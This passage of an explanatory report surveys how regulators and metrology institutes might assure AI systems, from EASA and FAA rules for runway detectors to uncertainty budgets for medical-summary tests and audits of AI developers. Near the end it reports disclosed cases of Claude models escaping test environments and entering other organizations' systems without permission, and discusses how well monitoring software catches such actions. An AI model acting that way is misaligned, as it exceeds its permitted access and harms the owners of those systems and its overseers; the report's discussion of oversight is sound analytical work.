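Another method puts a safety margin around each box. *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (2025) applies it to several detection networks. In a simple version, the company takes 999 new images and measures how much each predicted box would have to grow to contain the real runway. It sorts these amounts and enlarges every future box by the 950th smallest. The enlarged box will then contain the runway at least 95% of the time on average, provided later images are statistically like the 999. The guarantee doesn't depend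 on how the network works, but heavy rain could invalidate it by making the images too different. The method also can't predict which boxes will fail to contain the runway.

The company also checks that small changes to an image, such as slight noise, don't move the box much. Tests can't cover every possible image, so researchers want mathematical proofs. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) describes how the program Reluplex proved ten properties of early networks for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. Those networks take five numbers as input, while a one-megapixel color image contains three million. This stage yields test results, error limits and perhaps a few proofs.

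The second V starts when the company moves the model from its training computers to the smaller computer on the aircraft. Engineers may have to rewrite the network or store its parameters less precisely, and either could change its outputs. They run both versions on the same images and document any differences. DO-178C applies to the resulting code as it would to any other, and a similar standard applies to the electronics. Engineers then test the complete landing system against its original requirements and recheck the data and training records for inconsistencies.

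In service, a separate monitor can flag images outside the domain, such as those with fog, and alert the pilots to ignore the detector. The airline records the detector's performance so that the company can investigate misses. A research project for EASA developed a practical version of the whole process, with methods for checking data and robustness, and EASA (2024) planned to use the findings in its rules. A company that followed every stage could estimate how often the detector misses runways like those in its tests, but it would still be much less certain about other runways.

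### Toward advanced automation

On June 3, 2026, EASA published a proposed third issue of its AI concept paper, which explores future rules before they become binding. It opened the draft for comment until August 12. EASA (2026) said it added level 3 systems, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and symbolic AI (reasoning from explicit knowledge). Level 3 could include operations with nobody present.

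mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post on the opening chapters, describes two ways to oversee such a system. A person can watch remotely and step in when it raises an alert, or an independent "operational oversight system" can do the job that a watchful person would. The second option moves much of the burden of proof to the overseer. If the overseer also uses machine learning and trains on similar data, both could misread the same situation, much as identical software can defeat four reactor channels at once.

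EASA also proposes a credit for safety benefits, which could lower an AI system's required assurance level by one step if the system makes operations safer overall. The credit would not apply to catastrophic failures or lower the level below a set minimum, and a special board would decide whether to grant it. A good argument for this is that a detector that prevents many runway accidents could be worth having even if it causes a few. But the company would have to estimate the benefit before the system entered service, when it has the least evidence and the most reason to be optimistic. The draft partly addresses this by suggesting "shadow operations", where the system runs and produces real data before anyone relies on it.

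The binding rules are further behind. Comments on the November 2025 proposal closed in March 2026, and *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported in September that EASA had not yet published its responses. A second proposal, planned for 2026 but not yet released in September, is meant to connect the general requirements to the rules for aircraft design, flight operations, air traffic control and other areas. EASA's plan for this work, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, lists 17 regulations and sets of rules that the agency intends to amend.

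Companies don't have to wait for all of this, because EASA can set special conditions for individual projects. Bezzecchi and colleagues expected the first approvals by the end of 2025. Dubois, in *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications*, wrote that systems that warn of runway overruns would likely come first, followed by systems that detect other aircraft.

### The missing standard

EASA's papers set out what a company must show, but engineers also need an agreed way to show it, as DO-178C provides for ordinary software. The equivalent for machine learning will be a single text from a joint committee of EUROCAE and SAE International, numbered ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States.

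The committee's proposal would add an ML layer between the existing standards for whole systems and those for software and electronics, leaving both unchanged. The new unit, called an ML constituent, is one or more models together with the data processing they need. Engineers would assess it as a single item, so a fault in the code that crops camera images would count as well as a fault in the network.

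The committee deliberately limited the first edition to models that learned offline from labeled examples and do not adapt in service. The edition also stops at assurance level C and leaves out information security and human factors. The committee has begun separate work on those two subjects and plans a second edition that would cover reinforcement learning and other techniques.

The standard's target publication date keeps moving. An older version of EUROCAE's committee page gave December 31, 2025. In August 2025, the committee was aiming for June 2026 and had about 1,800 comments from an SAE ballot to work through. EUROCAE's current page, *WG-114*, gives December 31, 2026, and still lists the standard as a draft. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026), a paper on using AI in safety-critical engineering, confirms that the standard was unpublished on October 2, 2026. A companion document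 of worked examples, once planned for the second quarter of 2026, now has a target of June 2027, so the first companies to use the standard may have to do so without the examples.

According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA worries that the standard will arrive too late to support its rulemaking, and the FAA thinks the draft puts too much weight on how developers work and too little on how the finished model behaves. The FAA has long accepted process evidence for ordinary software, but reviewers can also read the finished code, which they mostly can't do with a neural network.

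### The FAA's case-by-case approach

The FAA has chosen to learn from real projects before writing general rules. In its 2024 roadmap, it tells applicants to use existing procedures unless they are clearly inadequate. It separates "learned" AI, which stays frozen after approval, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing, and only learned AI is eligible for early approvals. The FAA also warns against treating AI as if it were a person, because the designers and developers must remain accountable.

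When a project raises a question the rules don't answer, the FAA and the applicant settle it in a document called an issue paper. Collins Aerospace used this process for a function that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. A compact neural network replaced an algorithm that needed much more computing power. Collins described the network, its operating domain, training data and test results, and agreed with the FAA on what evidence would satisfy the existing rules.

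The network had to meet the normal requirements for its assurance level. But that was level D, which covers failures with minor effects, and the pilots could ignore a bad recommendation. The case shows that the FAA and a manufacturer can agree on a form of evidence for a neural network, but it only weakly supports using the same evidence where a mistake could hurt someone. The main account of the case also comes partly from Collins, where Cofer works.

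For future projects, the FAA wants evidence about the model itself. The applicant would measure how closely the outputs match the correct answers, what error to expect in use, and how much confidence the statistics justify. It would also test how much small changes in the input change the output, how the model behaves outside its operating domain, and whether the data cover all valid inputs. For the runway detector, the W-shaped process would produce most of this evidence anyway. A company that sells in both the United States and Europe might still have to prepare two sets of documents, and Bezzecchi and colleagues warn that the extra cost could keep some safety improvements off aircraft.

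### Nuclear plants and drug factories

Nuclear regulators have mostly fitted AI into the principles they already had. The 2021 study for Britain's ONR found those principles broad enough to cover AI. ONR and the Environment Agency later ran a sandbox, a trial in which regulators and developers could discuss possible uses of AI before anyone applied for permission. They considered AI that supports claims about the structural integrity of a plant and AI that controls a robot in a confined space.

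In September 2024, ONR and its American and Canadian counterparts published joint advice for developers to begin with existing nuclear standards and consider how much autonomy the AI has and how much harm its failure could cause. A study for the US NRC the same year found that some of the agency's guides assume a person will do work that an AI system might take over.

ONR's limits on reliability claims suit AI rather well. In the lowest safety class, ONR may accept a claim of one failure in 100 demands. Supporting that claim at 95% confidence takes only about 300 independent demands without a failure. A network that checks weld images might pass such a test. It would still need other safeguards around it, but nuclear plants already have those.

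Draft European rules for drug manufacturing are stricter about the type of model they allow. In July 2025, the European Commission and PIC/S published a draft Annex 22 to the EU's manufacturing guide and took comments until October. In critical uses, which affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity, the draft allows only static models that give identical outputs for identical inputs. A company could use a frozen network to look for cracks in vials, but not one that kept learning on the production line.

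Under the draft, the company must describe the intended use, keep test data separate from training data and set acceptance criteria before testing. The model has to perform at least as well as the process it replaces, so if human inspectors catch 98% of cracked vials, the model has to catch at least 98%. This requires measuring the inspectors' catch rate, which many factories may never have done carefully.

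Engineers can also make a large language model deterministic, so the rule about identical outputs would not exclude one. The draft excludes generative AI and language models from critical uses by name. For other uses, it expects a qualified person to take responsibility for checking the output.

### Is this too narrow to matter?

All these limits favor small models with one job, but many companies want to use general-purpose ones. Engineers can describe a runway detector's operating domain with angles, distances and weather, but nobody knows how to divide all the text a language model could receive into regions and check each one. A company that buys a language model usually can't document the training data either, so it lacks much of the evidence that learning assurance is supposed to provide.

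Regulators reply that they have to start somewhere. AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025) reports that EASA regards its first proposal as a foundation it can adapt later. In the June draft, EASA says artificial general intelligence, a system able to do almost any task, "falls outside the boundaries of what can presently be certified". But it leaves room for off-the-shelf language models in specific roles, with strict limits on criticality and careful performance tests.

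Extending existing regimes is reasonable for a frozen language model that performs one narrow task. If the model only turns spoken radio frequencies into numbers on a display, engineers can list the valid outputs and test it on thousands of recordings. The case is less convincing for an assistant that discusses an unfamiliar emergency with the crew. A company could freeze that model too, but would still have trouble stating what conditions it had tested.

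The regulators' timetable is also slow. In Halldale's article, Andrew Mitchell, head of training at a Spanish flight school, says EASA does not expect to approve any level 2 or 3A system before 2035, or any level 3B system before 2050. Developers may well have moved on to quite different models by then.

The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, thinks regulators may already be going too far. It wants people to remain the only decision-makers and considers "black box" systems unsuitable for safety-critical uses. It also cautions against rules that could seem to give AI even limited operational authority. EASA's level 2, in which the AI can act while a person oversees it, appears to give AI that authority.

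Aviation companies can still use general-purpose models as engineering tools. EASA would treat them much like other development tools, so a company might not need to qualify a language model that drafts test procedures for its runway detector, as long as engineers independently checked every draft.

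## The case for building a measurement science for AI first

Learning assurance depends heavily on test scores, such as how often a network finds the runway. People who want to build AI metrology first think most of these scores are not yet good enough to support a qualification decision. They use the term "AI metrology" to mean measuring the performance, reliability and safety of AI systems, not using AI in measuring instruments. A drug company can qualify a sterilizer because everyone involved agrees on what a degree is and how to calculate a thermometer's error, but AI testers have no comparable agreement.

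Keller, Steed and Bergman write in *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, a post from the US government's AI testing center, that many evaluations "do not precisely articulate what has been measured". Song, Xue and colleagues (2025) similarly find that methods for measuring AI risk generally lack standardization, repeatability and precision. Their research agenda, *The Singapore Consensus*, drew on a meeting of more than 100 participants from 11 countries.

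### What a test of medical summaries would need

Suppose a hospital wants a language model to summarize patients' notes before appointments, and the vendor advertises it as "97% reliable at summarizing medical notes". That figure means very little to a metrologist until the vendor defines the quantity being measured and supplies a reference, a repeatable procedure and an uncertainty budget.

The measurand is the quantity the test should determine, and "reliability" could refer to several such quantities. The vendor might have taken 100 sets of notes, each with ten important facts, and found that the summaries kept 970 of the 1,000 facts. If the 30 omissions fell in 30 different summaries, only 70% of the summaries were complete, but if they fell in three, 97% were. Neither figure accounts for false statements the model added, or for the difference between a missing penicillin allergy and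 a missing knee operation.

The hospital needs something narrower. It could take discharge notes from its own wards and measure the proportion of summaries that include every current medicine and allergy and don't contradict the notes. It would also have to keep the configuration fixed, including the model version and the model's instructions.

Measurement also needs a reference. A technician checks a thermometer against a better thermometer, but the usual reference for a summary is the opinion of clinicians, who make mistakes and disagree. Suppose 98% of the summaries are acceptable, and the clinicians misjudge 3% of the good ones and 3% of the bad ones. They will pass 95.1% of the summaries (0.98 × 0.97 + 0.02 × 0.03), so the model will appear to fail 4.9% of the time, more than twice its true rate of 2%. The hospital could correct for this if it knew the clinicians' error rate, but it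 has no more reliable judge with which to measure that rate.

Other testers who follow the same procedure have to get the same result. Small choices can change the result, such as how testers word the prompt, how much randomness they allow in the output, and whether they accept "drug allergy" for "penicillin allergy". Song and colleagues note that evaluations of AI systems' values can give very different results depending on simple aspects of the experimental design. Testers can save clinicians' time by having another language model do the marking, but Keller and colleagues list the reliable use and validation of such markers as an open question. If the supplier updates the marking model, the hospital's measuring instrument changes, perhaps without anyone noticing.

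An uncertainty budget lists each source of error and its size. Suppose clinicians pass 92% of 400 summaries:

| Source of error | Standard uncertainty (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Which 400 notes the testers happened to choose | 1.4 |
| Variation between runs of the same model | 0.5 |
| Disagreement among markers | 1.5 |
| Wording of the prompt | 1.0 |
| Combined | 2.3 |

The 1.4 comes from √(0.92 × 0.08/400), and the next three figures are invented for illustration. If the errors are independent, they combine as the thermometer's did. Doubling the combined figure gives a range with about 95% confidence, so the result is 92%, plus or minus 4.6 points. A tester who considered only the choice of notes would report plus or minus 2.7 points. Marking four times as many summaries would narrow the range only to about plus or minus 4 points, because disagreement among markers and the wording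 of the prompt would then account for most of the uncertainty.

AI developers and researchers seldom need a budget like this to publish a score. Keller and colleagues note that some benchmark results lack error bars or other basic expressions of uncertainty. Even when error bars are reported, they may cover only part of the budget. *Toward Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) distinguishes the confidence interval around a benchmark score from the variation between repeated runs, and a tester who reports only one has not accounted for the other.

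*From Black-Box Confidence to Measurable Trust in Clinical AI* (2026) applies the same ideas to clinical AI by treating the AI as an instrument that "measures" the patient's state. It argues that AI should meet a standard equivalent to the calibration hospitals expect of other instruments. This approach works well for a model that estimates something with a single true value, such as blood pressure. It is harder to apply to a summary, because two doctors could write quite different summaries of the same notes and both be right.

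Britain's National Physical Laboratory (NPL) has so far worked mostly on narrower problems, such as the automated analysis of heart recordings, AI that reads mammograms, uncertainty in data from wearable sensors, and pollen classification. In tasks like these, testers can often check the output against a diagnosis or a physical measurement. These tasks are a sensible place to start, but success on them would not show that the same methods work for free text.

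### How datasets differ from physical standards

NPL proposes that metrology institutes supply standard datasets, including benchmark sets built from calibrated measurements. A hospital in Leeds and a vendor in California could then test a summarizer on the same notes. But a dataset is a much less dependable standard than a reference thermometer.

The main difficulty is leakage of test data into training data. A thermometer doesn't become more accurate because it has been in the calibration bath before, but a language model may do much better on test notes it was trained on. Suppose a model handles 80% of new notes correctly and 100% of notes it has memorized. If a fifth of the test set has leaked, it will score 0.2 × 100% + 0.8 × 80%, or 84%, which is four points higher than its accuracy on the hospital's new notes.

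In 2024, Hugh Zhang and colleagues at the data company Scale AI tested for this effect in mathematics by commissioning about a thousand new school arithmetic problems to match a popular public set. Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of the public problems tended to lose more, which suggests that they had partly memorized those problems. The most advanced models of the time showed little sign of this. The experiment shows that leakage can inflate scores, but all of the models tested are now old, so it doesn't show how much leakage inflates scores today. Keller and colleagues still list measuring the overlap between training and test data as an open question, and outsiders can seldom inspect a commercial model's training data.

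One remedy is to keep the test secret. In July 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched an evaluation program that grades models on exclusive data (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). Its first phase covers quantum science, genomics and public safety (Bennet, 2026, *NIST Launches New Testbed Program to Evaluate AI Model Performance*). Song and colleagues would ideally make testing double-blind, so that evaluators can't directly access the model's parameters and developers don't know exactly which tests the evaluators run.

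But keeping the questions secret makes a test harder for others to check. If the answer key contains mistakes, outside researchers cannot find them. A developer that runs the model on its own servers may also see the questions during the first test, and it has more reason than any other company to use them.

Datasets also go out of date. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) gives a general model of an instrument's reading:

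z = g(q, s, e) + ε

Here z is the reading, q the true quantity, s the state of the instrument, e the environment and ε the error. The paper describes how laboratory instruments can drift, saturate and respond to interfering substances. AI tests have similar faults. A test built from medical notes drifts as doctors start prescribing medicines that the notes don't mention. It saturates once every good model scores close to 100%, because its scores no longer distinguish between them. Leaked answers resemble an interfering substance because they raise the reading without changing the true quantity.

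The last difference is that scores on different datasets have no common unit. A temperature in degrees Celsius means the same thing in a factory and a hospital. But a model that scores 90% on one set of notes might be only as good as a model that scores 70% on another, because the second set might be harder.

*A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (2026) tries to solve this by converting different metrics to bands from 0 to 4. A success rate of 80% or more earns a 4, but a failure rate must be below 5% to earn a 4, and one between 10% and 20% earns a 2. A model that gets 85% of summaries right and 15% wrong could therefore receive a 4 or a 2, depending on whether the tester counts successes or failures. Scores on the same 0-to-4 scale therefore still lack a common unit. According to the paper, perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, is also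 comparable only between models that split text into pieces in the same way and use the same body of text.

### Aviation, nuclear power and AI compared

Equipment from the earlier sections shows how far the medical summarizer is from an ordinary qualification test.

| | Aviation: angle-of-attack vane | Nuclear: pressure transmitter | AI: summarizer of medical notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurand | Error in the reported angle | Error in the reported pressure during an accident | Proportion of acceptable summaries, with "acceptable" defined by each tester |
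| Reference | Calibrated angle | Calibrated pressure gauge | Clinicians' opinions of a set of notes |
| Unit under test | A vane of the approved design | An artificially aged sample of the design | One version of a model, with its prompt and settings |
| Test conditions | Standard laboratory tests for temperature, vibration, moisture and lightning | Radiation, shaking and steam, following the plant's accident curve | Notes and prompts that the tester selects |
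| Main source of uncertainty | Whether service conditions stay within the tested range | Whether the oven reproduces decades of aging, and whether other units match the sample | Disagreement among markers, prompt wording, leakage and unfamiliar kinds of notes |
| Responsible institution | The manufacturer produces the evidence, and the FAA or EASA reviews it | The plant's owner qualifies the equipment, and the national regulator oversees it | Usually the developer, or an assessor it chooses |

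The last cell is somewhat disputed. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that AI safety claims "still rely entirely on company-produced evaluations or company-selected vendors". "Entirely" is too strong, because government institutes also test AI systems. But no institute has a duty comparable to the FAA's to review the evidence before a general-purpose model goes on sale.

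The table also makes the older industries look better than they are, because its examples, vanes and transmitters, are hardware. The aviation column would look much less tidy for software, which the industry has qualified for decades without an agreed unit of reliability. That history is a serious problem for the claim that AI must have a measurement science before anyone can qualify it. Supporters of the claim can answer that reviewers learn much less from inspecting a neural network than from inspecting ordinary code, so testers have to get more of their evidence from measured behavior.

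### Britain: a new center and five principles

NPL makes the fullest case for giving this work to metrology institutes. It argues that these institutes already specialize in uncertainty and traceability, can work with competing companies without favoring any, and belong to an international system for comparing measurement standards. Germany, France, South Korea and the United States have similar institutes.

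In January 2026, NPL announced that it would lead a new Centre for AI Measurement, which the British government is funding. A notice on Find a Tender, the government's procurement site, values the contract at £10.5 million before tax for the four years from April 2026. That is about £2.6 million a year, while the largest AI developers spend billions.

The Centre is still choosing which problems to tackle first, and NPL asked for evidence until October 9 to help it decide (Crick, 2026, *Have your say on AI testing and assurance in the UK*). NPL scheduled the opening event for November 10, with talks on moving "from frameworks to protocols" (*Centre for AI Measurement official launch*). The Centre plans to develop measurement methods, help companies try them in real settings, and coordinate the work of others.

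Its most developed public statement so far comes from a scientific meeting that NPL held in October 2025. Wright, Clarke and colleagues (2026), in *Getting the Measure of AI*, summarize the discussions, and Hoffmann, in *Getting the Measure of AI*, a shorter article, lists five principles:

- Make AI concepts and standards understandable across sectors and professions.
- Evaluate an AI system according to its purpose and the consequences of failure.
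- Measure whole systems and their effects in the real world, not just models.
- Provide transparency, explanations and accountability.
- Evaluate the system throughout its life, with traceability and feedback.

These principles help organize assurance, but none of them defines the quantity to measure or provides a reference to compare it against. The advice to measure real-world effects may also make a test harder to repeat. If the hospital measures how often doctors prescribe the wrong medicine after reading a summary, the result depends on the doctors as well as the model. Another hospital could run the same test on the same model and get a different result that is also correct.

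### China: reference datasets and national centers

China's plan is more directly about metrology. In May 2026, the State Administration for Market Regulation and the National Development and Reform Commission issued a guideline on building up AI metrology. Xinhua's *Chinese authorities unveil roadmap for AI metrology capacity building* (2026) lists its six areas: foundational support, general technology, core technology, technical standards for metrology, the metrology service industry, and the use of AI to improve metrology. (The last area is about AI as a measuring tool, which is a separate subject.)

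The guideline covers 14 sectors, including manufacturing, healthcare and transportation. Tang (2026), in *Advancing AI Metrology Capabilities*, says it calls for standard reference datasets, test datasets, and a class of datasets with "top-tier metrological characteristics". This last class seems to correspond to a country's primary measurement standards, from which other standards take their values. The guideline also calls for standard devices for AI metrology and research on monitoring the internal states of AI systems. It aims to make AI performance "measurable, comparable and traceable".

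This closely matches the case for metrology, but a government can't make a dataset a primary standard just by declaring it one. The kilogram works as a unit because laboratories can compare masses and get consistent results. Chinese institutes would have to show similar consistency for their datasets, and keep those datasets out of the training data of the companies the institutes want to help. In June, the market regulator described its new research centers and pilot projects as the next step, so the hardest work was still ahead.

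### The United States: a research agenda and an unsettled center

The US testing center is part of NIST and was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) when Keller and colleagues wrote their post. They group their questions under test validity, interpretation of results and measurement in the field. For example, they ask how well pre-deployment tests predict what happens afterward, and what human performance would make a suitable baseline. They answer few of them, but the list is useful because it separates problems that a single benchmark score would hide.

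The center has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. In October 2026, Scale AI published DualChem, the first benchmark from its partnership with the center. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) says DualChem should help government agencies judge the risk that models pose in chemistry.

In early November, the Associated Press reported that the center had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*, 2026). It also said that staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office (PBS News, *AP sources*, 2026). NPL considers independence a major advantage of metrology institutes, and this case suggests that public funding does not guarantee it. A measurement center also needs independence from politicians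 who may want a model to pass or fail.

The center published again within weeks, releasing a draft guide, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), on November 24 and inviting comments until February 22. ("SI" here means "super intelligence," not the international system of units.) Uplift is how much better people do a task with an AI system than without it. It is a promising measurand because a tester can randomly assign people to work with or without the AI and compare the results. Uplift still depends on who takes part and which task they attempt.

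### An international network without a common scale

Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States formed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024. In December 2025, it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. The UK Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* (2025) mainly credits the network with exchanging knowledge and helping members agree on good practice.

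China has the most detailed plan for AI reference datasets but is not listed as a member of the network, which is best placed to compare them. A natural next step for the network would be to give several institutes the same frozen model and written procedure, then see how much their results differ. National laboratories compare physical standards in this way. For AI, the comparison would show how much of a score depends on the laboratory, which few evaluators can currently estimate.

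### What a theory of measurement would add

*Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (Perrier, 2025) outlines a formal theory that would address whether a single number can describe "capability", a question that better datasets would not settle. Perrier thinks AI evaluation currently resembles "a sort of wild-west of largely incommensurable practices".

Perrier starts from the representational theory of measurement, in which a number is meaningful only if it preserves relationships between real things. If testers give each AI system x a capability score f(x), then f(A) ≥ f(B) must hold exactly when A is at least as capable as B. Such a score can exist only if the comparisons are transitive, meaning that if A is at least as capable as B, and B as C, then A is at least as capable as C.

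AI systems can easily break this condition. Suppose that on surgical notes, model A summarizes best, then B, then C. On psychiatric notes the order is B, C, A, and on pediatric notes it is C, A, B. If the better model is the one that wins on more kinds of notes, then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, which no set of scores can represent. Averaging over the notes would produce a ranking, but the winner could change with the number of pediatric notes in the test. Perrier concludes that a single scale of capability might not exist, and that testers may need several scales or only a partial ordering.

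The type of scale also determines what engineers can do with a result. A leaderboard position is ordinal, so it shows that A is ahead of B but not by how much. Temperature in Celsius is on an interval scale, where differences are meaningful but the zero is arbitrary. Energy use is on a ratio scale, with a true zero, so one model can use twice as much as another. Risk calculations like the one for Sizewell B multiply failure probabilities, so engineers couldn't use a leaderboard position in them. The proportion of unacceptable summaries would at least have a true zero, provided everyone agreed on what "unacceptable" meant.

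Perrier divides AI into five layers: hardware, supporting software, the model, its behavior on tasks, and its effects in a wider context. The layers generally get harder to measure in that order. A technician can use a calibrated meter to measure the electricity a model uses to write a summary. Testers can count acceptable summaries once they have defined what counts as acceptable, but they can only infer trustworthiness from several indirect signs.

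To keep these apart, Perrier suggests that every measurement claim should declare four things: what real things it describes, what numbers it uses, how the numbers represent the things, and which changes of scale would preserve the meaning. A vendor that had to do this for "97% reliable" would probably find it had not decided whether it was counting facts or summaries. This may be the most practical part of the proposal, since buyers could ask for the declarations now. The wider theory is still an outline, and Perrier acknowledges unresolved problems with models that change over time and with companies that allow access only to outputs.

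### Can anyone measure fairness?

Many people also want AI systems to be fair, accountable and trustworthy, and critics object that these are social judgments, not quantities. In the NPL report *A Life Cycle for Trustworthy and Safe Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2024), Levene, Adel and colleagues partly agree. They class robustness as a technical property, algorithmic fairness as a socio-technical one and accountability as a social one, and they think metrics can help only with the first two kinds. NPL admits that most metrology institutes probably lack the social expertise and will need partners.

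Even an apparently simple measure of fairness involves a judgment. Suppose older patients' notes have 20 important facts on average and younger patients' notes have five, and a summarizer omits 2% of the facts in both groups. The omission rates are equal, but the summarizer omits an average of 0.4 facts per older patient and 0.1 per younger patient, or four times as many for older patients. The hospital would still have to decide whether to compare rates or omissions per patient, even if it could count omissions more precisely.

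Defenders of AI metrology reply that psychologists have measured abstract traits for more than a century. Perrier points to item response theory, which estimates a hidden ability from answers to questions of different difficulty. In its simplest form, the chance of a correct answer is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(b − θ))

where θ is the ability of the person or model and b is the difficulty of the question. A model with an ability of 1 answers a question of difficulty 0 correctly 73% of the time, and one of difficulty 2 only 27% of the time. If two tests share some questions, testers can use those to place both tests on the same scale. That would go some way toward supplying the missing unit, although its zero would be arbitrary and a leak of the shared questions would spoil the link. The formula also assumes that questions have the same order of difficulty for every model. The models that ranked differently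 on surgical, psychiatric and pediatric notes would violate that assumption.

Signal detection theory, from the study of perception, offers another method. Suppose two versions of the summarizer flag statements they are unsure about. Version X flags 90% of its wrong statements and 30% of its right ones, while version Y flags 70% and 10%. X catches more errors but raises more false alarms. The method converts each percentage to a position on a normal curve and subtracts the second from the first. For X that gives 1.28 − (−0.52), and for Y 0.52 − (−1.28), so both come to about 1.8. The versions are equally good at recognizing their own errors, but X is more cautious. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026) applies methods from this field to three language models, including GPT-5, and identifies an important limitation in common measures of how well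 a model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones.

This reply rebuts the claim that nobody can measure an abstract trait, but it does less to show that a particular test measures the trait people care about. Keller and colleagues give the example of people using a benchmark of accuracy on math problems to make claims about "mathematical reasoning". Song and colleagues see the same weakness in tests for deception and power-seeking.

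Qualification also involves social judgments. Somebody had to decide, for example, that a one-in-a-million chance of a surviving microbe was acceptable. But that decision set a limit on a quantity technicians could already estimate. With fairness, people have to make a social judgment before there is a quantity to measure. A metrology institute can help them state that judgment clearly, but it has no special authority to make it.

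### Does the measurement science have to come first?

NPL concedes that the rigor of metrology makes it hard to develop methods quickly, and that measurement institutes have far less money and fewer staff than large technology companies. If hospitals waited for a complete science of AI measurement, they might wait through many generations of models, and patients would miss any benefits in the meantime. Using AI sooner would mean relying on scores of unknown quality.

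A wide safety margin can sometimes resolve this. Song and colleagues expect better metrology to reduce the need for wide margins, which implies that evaluators can use them until then. If the hospital requires 90% of summaries to be acceptable and its test is uncertain by 4.6 percentage points, it could require a measured score of at least 94.6%, much as a drug company allows for its thermometer's error. A crude measurement is good enough if the model passes comfortably and the hospital can tolerate the remaining failures.

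The same approach fails for demanding targets. If the hospital could accept only one dangerous summary in 10,000, clinicians who misjudge 3% of summaries could not tell a suitable model from one a hundred times worse. A margin also doesn't help with errors that are missing from the budget. The hospital can allow for 4.6 points of known uncertainty, but not for an unknown number of leaked notes or a definition of "acceptable" that omits the mistake most likely to hurt a patient.

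## The case for overseeing developers and users instead of certifying AI products

If nobody can measure a general-purpose model well enough to qualify it, a regulator could examine the company that built it instead. A user could also treat the model like a new employee, with tests, supervision and limited authority. Or governments could let companies sell it freely and make them pay for any harm it does.

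### Why oversight might attach to the developer

Qualifying a product requires stating its conditions of use, and a general-purpose model has too many to state. The same model might summarize medical notes and write payroll software. Certifying it for summarizing notes would cover a tiny part of what customers do with it, and a certificate for every use would mean almost nothing. But the developer has some influence over all these uses, because it trains the model, decides when to release it and can withdraw it.

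Models can also do harm before they become products that could be certified. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that Anthropic has disclosed four cases in which its Claude models entered other organizations' systems without permission after reaching the internet from test environments. Meta and OpenAI have disclosed testing incidents too. Certifying products as fit for sale would not have addressed these incidents, because they happened during the developers' own tests.

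Regulators in older industries already oversee companies. Medicines inspectors look at a drug company's quality unit as well as its sterilizers, and the FAA supervises the Boeing engineers who approve work on the agency's behalf. But these regulators also require evidence about the product.

### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI.) The two-page accord sets out four layers of oversight but no dates. The companies agreed on dates in December, and Stan (2026) lists them in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

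| Layer | What it should do | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and stop them from entering computer systems in unintended ways | Announce a roadmap by December 31, 2026, and have minimum internal standards in place by January 31, 2027 |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that the company fixes problems | Form the team by December 31, 2026 |
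| External auditor or evaluator | Assess independently whether the controls work | Hire the auditor by December 31, 2026, with no date for finishing the work |
| Independent board committee | Receive reports from the teams and auditors and make sure the company fixes problems | Aim to meet by January 31, 2027 |

The accord is voluntary. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. The vice president likewise prefers working with the companies to regulating them (Robles, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, 2026). Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called the accord a start and said the aim was to give the public confidence that the technology "works in the way that we intend" (The Hitavada, *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’*, 2026).

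The accord's main advantage is speed. The companies committed to hiring auditors within about three months of signing, whereas EASA still hadn't finished its first AI rules ten months after proposing them.

Critics doubt that companies will police themselves strictly. In The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), former prime minister Rishi Sunak, who created Britain's government institute for testing AI, says companies "can't be left to mark their own homework". The external auditor is supposed to prevent that. But Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord does not define who is qualified to audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, so an auditor could assess controls it had helped design. Desai's company sells AI audits and could benefit from stricter rules, but the criticism is sound. A company can meet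 the December deadline just by signing a contract, a month before it must have the standards an auditor might check.

The administration had reportedly considered creating an independent regulator to vet AI models. Faegre Drinker (2026) summarizes a July news report that the Treasury secretary had helped develop the proposal. The regulator would resemble FINRA, the industry-funded body that oversees American brokers, and would report to the Securities and Exchange Commission. It would come much closer to approving products than the accord does.

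### What an audit of a company can show

Suppose a developer uses software to flag suspicious actions by its models, and its rules require staff to review every flag within a day. An auditor picks 60 flags at random and finds that staff reviewed all of them on time. By the 3/n rule, the auditor can be 95% confident that staff meet the deadline for at least 95% of flags.

That result does not show how many dangerous actions the software failed to flag. If the software catches 60% of attempts to break into other systems, the company can have perfect review records and still miss the other 40%. To measure the miss rate, the auditor would have to plant known attempts and count how many the software catches.

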